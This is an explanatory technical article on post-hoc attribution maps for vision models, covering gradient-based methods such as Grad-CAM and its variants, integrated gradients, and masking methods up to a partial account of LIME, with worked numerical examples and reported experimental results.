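# Attribution maps for image classifiers (Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and related methods) and their extension to scenes with several objects

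## What an attribution map is and what must be settled before making one

An attribution map gives every pixel or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output of a trained model. It is also called a saliency map or heat map, and can be overlaid on the image in colour. The methods that produce these maps are called post-hoc because they analyse a model after training and leave it unchanged. Engineers can use them to check whether a classifier that labels a photograph "wolf" depends on the animal or on the snow behind it.

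The best-known methods are Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internals, and LIME and SHAP, which work by covering parts of the image. Each explains one number at a time, and in computer vision that number has usually been a class score for the whole image. An object detector makes many predictions about one image, and explaining one of them requires more decisions than explaining a class score.

### What an image classifier computes

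An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one number for each class on a fixed list. These raw numbers are logits. They have no fixed scale and can be negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 4 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Because the softmax divides by the sum over all classes, the dog probability rises if the cat logit falls, even when the dog logit is unchanged. A multi-label classifier, which can report a dog and a cat in the same picture, usually converts each logit to a probability separately instead of using a softmax.

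A convolutional network computes logits from pixels mostly by sliding small filters across a grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs, and the next layer slides its own filters over those grids. The network examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells after its first layer and 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells after its fifth. The patterns grow more complex with depth, from corners and edges in the second layer to dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) treats a feature map as a map of where one visual pattern is present.

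The top left cell of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the image. Fully connected layers, which many classifiers place after the convolutional ones, lose this layout, so *Grad-CAM* (Cogswell, Das and colleagues, 2016) takes its maps from the last convolutional layers. The correspondence is loose, so a bright cell is a poor guide to exact outlines. In the object detector described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), neighbouring cells of the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart in the image, but a window of three by three cells draws on an area 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on the underlying network.

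Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches, say 14 rows of 14 for a 224×224-pixel image, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The attention step in every layer then updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. Each token keeps its place in the grid, so a map can hold one score per token, but after a few layers a token contains information from all over the image.

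### Gradients and masking

There are two basic ways to find out what an output depends on, and nearly every method uses one or both.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derive its meaning for images by replacing the network, in the neighbourhood of one image I₀, with a linear function:

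S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S_c with respect to I at I₀

If the gradient w is 0.02 at some pixel, brightening that pixel by 5 units raises the logit by about 0.1. A small change moves the score most at the pixels whose gradients are largest, whether positive or negative. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, or for every cell of a feature map. Because the network is highly non-linear, the gradient does not give the effect of a large change, such as taking the dog out of the picture.

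Masking makes the large change directly by covering a region, then runs the model again and records the difference in the output. If the dog probability falls from 0.72 to 0.30 when a patch covers the dog's head, the patch gets a score of 0.42. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square across photographs. In a photograph of a pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top label. In another photograph, which contained several objects, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to people's faces, but the score for the correct class depended on the dog. Strong activation in part of a network therefore doesn't prove that a given output depends on it, so an attribution method has to link the activity to a particular output.

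### The question behind a map

An attribution map is meant to show which parts of the input were most responsible for a prediction (Bacha and George, 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*). Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that the field has never agreed on what it is explaining. "Why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "why dog?" are different questions. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Two maps of the same image can therefore disagree simply because they address different questions.

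Whatever the question, the map shows only where the evidence lies, not what the model has picked up there. In Bacha and George's example, a map may highlight the stripes in a picture of a zebra, but it does not show whether the network learned them from zebras or from some unrelated pattern in its training data.

A prediction can also be wrong even when its map looks sensible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, explained the output of Google's Inception network for a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which is a reasonable region to use for recognising a guitar.

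People often supply the missing concept themselves, and sometimes that works well. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any maps, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing the maps, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. This case was favourable because snow fills its own region and has a familiar name. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an unfavourable case, in which a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sepia covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent regions can explain the prediction.

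### What a detector outputs

An object detector returns a list of detections, each a box with a class and a confidence. It separates instances, so two dogs should yield two boxes. Most detectors score far more candidate boxes, or proposals, than there are objects, then discard most of them.

Faster R-CNN, by Ren and colleagues, detects objects in two stages. For an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the first stage starts from roughly 20,000 reference boxes, nine at each position of a feature map. For each box, it outputs corrected coordinates and an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box holds an object of any kind. The second stage takes the highest-scoring boxes, typically 300 at test time, gives each a probability for every class and adjusts its coordinates again.

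One-stage detectors do all of this in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. It gives each box a confidence, which combines the chance that the box contains an object with the expected fit of the box. It also gives each cell a probability for each class, given that the cell contains an object. A box's score for a class is its confidence multiplied by its cell's probability for that class, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a dog probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.72 for "dog".

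The standard measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are aligned except that one is shifted 10 pixels to the side, they share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With a shift of 20 pixels, it is 8,000 over 12,000, or 0.67.

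Many proposals cover the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for proposals, which would delete the box shifted by 10 pixels and keep the one shifted by 20. This leaves about 2,000 proposals per image. Because the procedure uses only overlap and score, it can delete a correct box when two objects are close together.

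Not every detector needs this step. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a network that outputs a fixed-size set of predictions. Training matches these predictions one to one with the true objects and assigns "no object" to the rest. Most convolutional detectors still rely on suppression, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, but their own convolutional model does not.

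A classifier's dog logit is at the same position in its output for every image, but a detector has no fixed place in its output for "the dog on the left". If someone covers part of a scene and runs the detector again, the dog's box may move or change class, or a duplicate that the detector previously discarded may replace it. Anyone making a map has to decide which new prediction counts as the old one. Segmentation models raise a similar difficulty because they assign a class to each pixel or draw a pixel-exact mask for each instance, so one object's prediction is spread over thousands of outputs.

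### Choices that come before the method

An attribution map explains a single number, the target score, which has to be chosen first. For a classifier, it can be the logit or probability of any class, not only the top-scoring one. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For a contrastive question, such as why a husky rather than a shih-tzu, the target is a difference, here the husky score minus the shih-tzu score. For a detected object, the target could be its class probability, its objectness, or the overlap between its original box and the box predicted after the image is altered. These scores may depend on different parts of the image.

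The next choice is the unit that receives a score. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and masking just one will rarely change the classifier's output. Square patches are simple but cut across objects. Superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, follow visible edges better, though they depend on the algorithm that draws them. Using fewer units also reduces the computation needed for masking, since 15 regions already have 32,768 combinations of present and absent, and every further region doubles the number. However, fewer units give a less detailed map, because a region that contains both a dog's ear and the sofa behind it gets one score for both.

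Masking also needs a baseline, the content that replaces the removed region, because a network needs a value at every pixel. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square, and later work used random pixels instead, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define the score with a region missing as the average score over everything that region might have contained, given the rest of the image. This average is hard to compute, so they simplify it by assuming that the missing features are independent of the visible ones and that the model is linear. Under those assumptions, filling the gap with average values gives the same result. Neither condition holds for photographs and deep networks, so a flat grey patch is more a convenience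 than a neutral choice.

The choice of baseline can distort a map. If the baseline is black, for example, replacing the pixels of a black cat changes the image little, so the cat will seem unimportant. Elisha and colleagues, however, compared ten attribution methods using black, blurred and noisy replacements and found the same trends each time. This is some evidence that the baseline doesn't much affect how methods rank, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't much affect any single map.

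The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Masking requires only inputs and outputs, so it works on a model behind a company's web service. Computing gradients requires access to the network itself. The class activation mapping of Zhou and colleagues also requires a particular architecture, in which the network averages each of its last feature maps and feeds the averages straight into the output layer. They had to rebuild and retrain standard classifiers to fit this design, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. However, access to the network makes maps faster to compute. Simonyan and colleagues needed one backward pass per map, while in 2016 LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network.

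### Where the methods came from

Occlusion tests and gradient maps for deep image classifiers appeared in November and December 2013. Simonyan and colleagues credit the gradient idea to earlier work on Bayesian classifiers. Class activation mapping followed in December 2015, with a conference version in 2016, and LIME came out early in 2016. Grad-CAM, first posted in October 2016 and published in 2017, extended class activation mapping to networks without the special final layers. SHAP also appeared in 2017. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, and tied that form to Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Three of the six methods already used Shapley's equations.

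Work on attribution maps naturally began with one class per image, because the networks that drew the most attention were classifiers trained on ImageNet. This collection has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, with one class label per image. A classifier trained on it outputs one list of scores, and any of those scores can be the target that a map explains. The maps also indicated where objects were, information missing from the labels. Zhou and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects without any boxes in the training data. Their error on the 2014 ImageNet test was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. Detectors already output boxes, so the gain there was presumably less striking. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) still described research on explaining detectors as limited and relatively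 scarce.

Attribution maps can distinguish several objects in a picture when the objects belong to different classes. Cogswell and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. If the photograph contained two boxers, the classifier would still produce only one "boxer" score for a map to explain.

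## Making a map from gradients and feature maps: Grad-CAM, its variants and integrated gradients

### Input gradients

The simplest gradient map uses the gradient of a class logit with respect to the input pixels. One backward pass gives three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and a rule combines them into one score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, add the three together, which gives a signed score.

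These maps look speckled, and the speckle can hide differences between classes. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, attribute the speckle to "shattered" gradients, which change erratically from one pixel to the next. Guided Backpropagation, a variant from 2014, produces cleaner maps by discarding negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, the step in a network that replaces negative values with zero. But the cleaner maps are no more specific to a class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, found that the Guided Backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical.

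SmoothGrad, from 2017, reduces the speckle by averaging. It adds random noise ε to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_m ∂S_c(x + ε_m)/∂x

Speckle that changes with the noise cancels out, leaving the more stable pattern. The sign of the gradient remains hard to interpret. If a network recognises a dog partly by its dark nose, brightening the nose lowers the dog logit, so the nose pixels have negative gradients even though they are evidence for the dog.

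### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) scores the cells of a feature map instead of the pixels. In the architecture it requires, each logit is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. If A_k(i,j) is the activation of channel k at cell (i,j), Z is the number of cells and w_k is the weight connecting channel k to class c, the logit is:

S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

Swapping the order of the two sums gives a score for each cell:

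M_c(i,j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j)

The average of M_c over all cells equals the logit, apart from any constant bias term, so the map divides the logit exactly among the cells. Draelos and Carin point out that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets already end this way, so they don't need to be rebuilt.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Other networks have no single weight w_k for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces it with an average gradient, which any differentiable network can supply. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map as follows:

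1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps A_k of one layer, normally the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit S_c with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: L_c(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(i,j)).
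5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 for display.

For VGG-16, a standard classifier with several fully connected layers at the end, the map has 14 by 14 cells before enlargement. In a network that does have CAM's design, every gradient in channel k equals w_k/Z, so their average does too. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, up to a constant factor that the rescaling removes.

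For example, in a made-up layer with two channels and four cells, the gradients average 0.4 in channel 1 and 0.5 in channel 2.

| Cell | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2, −0.4 | 0, 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Top right | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
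| Bottom right | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Grad-CAM multiplies the top left cell's activation of 2 by the channel's average gradient of 0.4, so that cell is the brightest in the map even though the gradient there is negative.

### What the Grad-CAM experiments found

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether the maps locate objects. They kept the pixels above 15% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. A prediction counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. On ImageNet validation images, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 61.1% for pixel gradients and 57.2% for CAM on a rebuilt VGG-16. The rebuilt network also misclassified more images (33.4% against 30.4%), which raised CAM's localization error. Among correctly classified images, these figures imply a correct box for about 64% with CAM and 62% with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's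 main advantage was that it didn't require changing the classifier.

Removing the ReLU in step 4 raised the error in a simplified version of the test from 59.7% to 75.0%, because cells with negative totals often belong to other classes in the picture.

For the human studies, the team multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed 43 online workers maps made from photographs with two classes of object and asked which class each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so even the Guided Grad-CAM maps were often hard to read.

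In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so workers on average favoured the more accurate network with either kind of map, and somewhat more strongly with Guided Grad-CAM.

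Neither study shows that the maps match what the network uses. To test this, the team compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM had the highest rank correlation, but it was still weak at 0.25, compared with 0.21 for CAM and 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation.

The maps still helped the team find gender bias in a classifier it had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The classifier reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the team found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

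In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog, which they present as robustness to adversarial noise. The result is also a warning that a bright map for "boxer" doesn't mean the network classified the image as a boxer, because rescaling each map to its own maximum hides how strong the evidence was.

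### When averaging misplaces the evidence

Draelos and Carin criticise Grad-CAM's averaging step. A channel's weight applies to the whole grid, so Grad-CAM cannot register that the same pattern helps the class in one place and hurts it in another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the average and multiplies gradient by activation cell by cell:

H_c(i,j) = Σ_k A_k(i,j) · ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j)

The last column of the invented example contains these products. Suppose a single fully connected layer with a bias of 1 follows the feature maps. The logit is then 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. Setting the top left cell to zero raises the logit to 1.5, so the cell that Grad-CAM marks as the strongest evidence for the class is actually evidence against it.

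When a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the cell-wise product is exact. The gradient at each cell is the layer's weight there, so the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, the weights no longer act separately, and exactness is no longer guaranteed. In networks with CAM's design, all the gradients within a channel are equal, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last layer before global average pooling. The criticism therefore matters little for an ordinary ResNet classifier explained at that layer. It matters more for earlier layers and for networks whose outputs depend on position, such as detectors.

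Even an exact map is exact only about cells, and enlarging it to cover the photograph brings back some uncertainty about which pixels mattered.

To measure how much Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ, Draelos and Carin trained modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 classifiers that end in one fully connected layer without averaging. They measured each map's distance from the locations the classifier used. They defined those locations by the cell-wise product of gradients and feature maps, so HiResCAM scored zero by construction. Grad-CAM's distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. Online workers also compared 250 pairs of maps. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map larger in 71% of judgements and the HiResCAM map larger in 14%. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%.

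Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the true outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin do not treat this as evidence for Grad-CAM, because a correct map can overlap badly with the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, for example, a correct map highlights the tracks. They also show chest scans on which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

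### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM

Other variants compute the weights from gradients differently or don't use gradients at all. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) lists their formulas side by side.

Grad-CAM++ (2018) was designed to highlight whole objects and several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM may highlight only a part. To compute each channel's weight, it discards negative gradients and uses higher-order derivatives to weight the positive ones unequally. In practice, it approximates these derivatives with the squares and cubes of ordinary gradients, which is valid only if the logit passes through an exponential function. It still uses one weight per channel, so it would also highlight the top left cell in the invented example.

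LayerCAM, from 2021, aims to get usable maps from earlier layers, whose finer grids show more detail. Like HiResCAM it works cell by cell, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

LayerCAM_c(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j)) · A_k(i,j))

This gives the top left cell of the example a score of 0, which avoids the false highlight. However, LayerCAM can still highlight a cell whose contributions sum to a negative number. If channel 2 also had an activation of 1 at that cell, the two channels would contribute −0.8 and +0.5. HiResCAM would add these to get −0.3 and leave the cell dark, while LayerCAM would ignore the negative contribution and show +0.5.

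A cell full of strong activations will nearly always have some positive gradients, whatever the class. Cai shows the effect on a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, using "yellow lady's slipper" as the target class, an orchid the network ranked least likely of its 1,000 classes. Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing, but LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ still highlighted both animals. Cai concludes that methods of this kind find prominent objects more than they explain predictions. The evidence is a single picture, but the formulas make the result unsurprising.

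Score-CAM, from 2020, avoids gradients because they can be noisy or close to zero in deep networks. It enlarges each feature map, uses it to mask the image and runs the network on the masked image. A softmax over the target class's logits from these runs gives the channel weights. This takes one run per channel, and a layer can have hundreds. Cai reports that Score-CAM took over 32 hours on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50, or about 2.3 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

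### Cell scores as Shapley values

The rules in these methods are mostly heuristic. Cai gives two of them a firmer basis by treating the prediction as a game whose players are the grid cells, each with its activations in all channels. A player's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when it is added to the game, taken over every order in which the players can be added.

Computing that exactly would take far too many runs. But if we replace the part of the network after the chosen layer with a linear approximation, adding a cell changes the score by the same amount whichever cells are already present. That amount is the gradient times the activation. HiResCAM's cell scores are therefore the Shapley values of the approximated network, and Grad-CAM's are a smoothed version of them.

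A straight line ignores the fact that gradients change as cells disappear. Take a single activation x = 2 and a score of x². The gradient is 4, so gradient times activation is 8, although setting x to zero lowers the score by only 4. Cai's ShapleyCAM corrects for this with the second derivatives H of the score:

W = gradient − ½ H·X, where X contains all the activations

In the example, H is 2, so W is 4 − ½·2·2 = 2, and W times the activation gives the correct 4. ShapleyCAM then averages W within each channel, as Grad-CAM does with gradients. The correction needs only one extra backward pass.

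ShapleyCAM makes little difference on ordinary networks. With a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet validation set, it scored 78.8 and Grad-CAM scored 78.6 on Cai's main measure, which has a maximum of 100 and combines how well the highlighted region preserves the prediction with how compact and consistent the map is. Cai's theory is the more valuable result because it explains what HiResCAM approximates and when the approximation should fail.

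### Which score, which layer, and transformers

All these methods can start from a logit or from a probability. Cai works out how the resulting Grad-CAM maps are related. If E_c is the map for the logit of class c before the ReLU, and p_c is its probability, the map for the probability is:

p_c Σ_k p_k (E_c − E_k), summed over the other classes k

For an image with probabilities of 0.72 for "dog", 0.27 for "cat" and 0.01 for "car", the map computed from the "dog" probability is almost entirely the dog map minus the cat map. The subtraction removes regions that support both classes. The map also vanishes when the network is nearly certain, because the probability p_k of every other class is then close to zero. For one photograph of an axolotl, which the network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the map from the probability was unusable, but the map from the logit was good.

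Cai suggests computing the map from the logit plus the logarithm of the probability, and tests this by darkening everything outside the highlighted region and measuring the average percentage drop in the target probability. With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18, the drop was 30% for maps from the logit, 33% for maps from the probability and 19% for maps from the combination. But the combined maps also highlight more of the picture, which helps to preserve the prediction, and the plain logit scored slightly better on Cai's overall measure.

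The choice of layer can have a much larger effect. Selvaraju and colleagues got their best maps from the deepest convolutional layer and progressively worse ones from earlier layers, which respond to small local features. When Cai tested HiResCAM on VGG-16, maps from the ReLU output just before the final pooling gave an average drop in probability of 25%. Maps from the convolution just before that ReLU gave a drop of 73%, about the same as when Cai gave the channels random weights. On a ResNet-50, a similar change of layer raised Grad-CAM's drop only from 14% to 17%.

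Transformers need an extra step because their layers output tokens. To apply Grad-CAM, a program puts the tokens back in their grid and treats each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. Cai tried this on Swin transformers, a family that limits attention to local windows and averages all tokens before the classifier. Grad-CAM worked at the layer just before the averaging, where the network has CAM's design. On the smallest model, the probability fell by 32% with Grad-CAM and 73% with random channel weights (a smaller drop is better). At the first normalization layer of the last block, Grad-CAM did worse than random weights in all four model sizes, with drops of 86% and 70% respectively on the smallest. ShapleyCAM did better than Grad-CAM at that layer, with a drop of 75% on the smallest model, but still did worse than random weights.

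Cai suspects that simple approximations cannot capture the attention step between this layer and the output. This would be a problem for transformers of the original design, because their classifier uses only one extra token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. The patch tokens after the last block therefore have no gradient, and a map has to come from an earlier layer, before an attention step.

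### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients scores pixels rather than feature maps, and addresses a different weakness of gradients, which is that they can be zero even for pixels that determine the score. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1, and both pixels are 1. Changing either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, although the score depends entirely on these two pixels. Networks behave similarly when an image contains more evidence for a class than a high score requires.

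Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), therefore collect gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x, which for a black baseline amounts to fading the picture in. For pixel i and a score F, the attribution is:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example with two pixels, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so its average is 0.5. Each pixel gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two values add up to the whole score of 1. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over perhaps 50 images along the path.

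The attributions always add up to the difference between the two ends:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Because of this property, called completeness, an attribution of 0.1 is a contribution of 0.1 to the score, which is not true of plain gradients. Integrated gradients also produces identical maps for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if their internals differ. Grad-CAM may not, because it uses an internal layer. SmoothGrad and SHAP also have this second property, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

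*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies certain desirable axioms. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof of uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore do not show that a straight line from a black image is the right path.

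The baseline directly affects the result because if a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero, and so is the pixel's attribution. With a black baseline, for example, the perfectly black pixels of a black cat get zero attribution. Expected Gradients is meant to reduce this problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from a dataset. In tests by Murphy and Shrestha, it scored about the same as integrated gradients with a single baseline.

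The images along the path also cause problems. Murphy and Shrestha built a function of two variables with one localized bump and measured the attribution at a fixed point while moving the bump in a circle. The bump never came near the point, but the attribution changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. On ImageNet photographs, most of the attribution from integrated gradients accumulated early on the path, where the images were still much closer to the baseline than to the photograph being explained.

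### Paths through distributions

Murphy and Shrestha propose Reveal-IG, which replaces the single image at each point of the path with a distribution of noisy images. The path starts from pure noise, where every pixel value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normalized units. It ends at a distribution centred on the actual photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25. Reveal-IG tracks the network's average score G over the distribution, and credits each pixel with the changes in G that come from shifting that pixel's mean μ_i and narrowing its spread σ_i:

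a_i = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μ_i · dμ_i/dt + ∂G/∂ℓ_i · dℓ_i/dt] dt, where ℓ_i = log σ_i²

Averaging over many images reduces the influence of any single odd point on the path. In the test with the moving bump, the false effect shrank but did not disappear. On photographs, most of Reveal-IG's attribution came from late in the path, when the distribution was already close to the image.

Murphy and Shrestha compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The scores below are insertion minus deletion. A score is high if restoring the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image raises the logit quickly and removing them from the original lowers it quickly. "Any sign" ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attribution, and "positive" ranks only the pixels that the map marks as supporting the class.

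| Method | ResNet-50, any sign | ResNet-50, positive | ViT-B/16, any sign | ViT-B/16, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Blur-IG | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

SmoothGrad was better than integrated gradients at finding influential pixels, but the signs of its attributions were nearly useless for telling whether a pixel supported or opposed the class. Blur-IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, matched Reveal-IG when the evaluation ignored signs but did far worse when it included them.

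Reveal-IG's attributions are still poor predictors of how the logit changes when pixels are removed. Murphy and Shrestha removed random sets of pixels and compared the change in the logit with the sum of the attributions. The agreement was 0.08 for Reveal-IG and 0.02 for integrated gradients, where 1 would be perfect. Reveal-IG also takes about 1.1 seconds per image on the ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 for integrated gradients. Its path ends at a slightly noisy version of the photograph, so its attributions add up to a change in the average score around the image. That average can differ from the network's score for the photograph itself.

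## Making a map by masking parts of the image: LIME, SHAP and RISE

Masking methods directly measure how hiding part of an image changes the target score, which gradient-based attributions often predict poorly. But one map can take thousands of runs of the model. The methods differ mainly in which combinations of regions they hide and how they average the results.

### Hiding one region at a time

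Occlusion hides one region at a time and scores it by the drop in the target score. Suppose a classifier examines a photograph of a dog on a lawn, divided into three regions. In this invented example, it gives the following scores for "dog":

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Head | 0.50 |
| Body | 0.30 |
| Grass | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.60 |
| Head and grass | 0.70 |
| Body and grass | 0.30 |
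| All three | 0.92 |

Hiding the head lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.30, so the head gets 0.62. The body gets 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 and the grass 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. Occlusion therefore ranks the grass above the body, although the classifier gives grass alone a score of zero. The three values add up to 1.16, more than the full score of 0.92, because the head and the grass together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and occlusion counts this extra amount in full for both.

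Occlusion can also miss evidence. If one visible eye is enough for a classifier to recognize a dog, hiding either eye alone doesn't change the output, so both eyes get a score of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem with decision trees that classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words each. A procedure that removed one word at a time missed many of the words the trees used, because the prediction often didn't change. LIME, which removes many words at once, found more than 90% of them.

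### LIME: fitting a simple formula to many masked images

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear formula to the results. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels with any standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Make N copies of the image, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the target score f.
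4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original image.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels. Its coefficients are the map.

If z_i is 1 when superpixel i is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the formula is:

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z_i

LIME chooses the coefficients φ to minimize the weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

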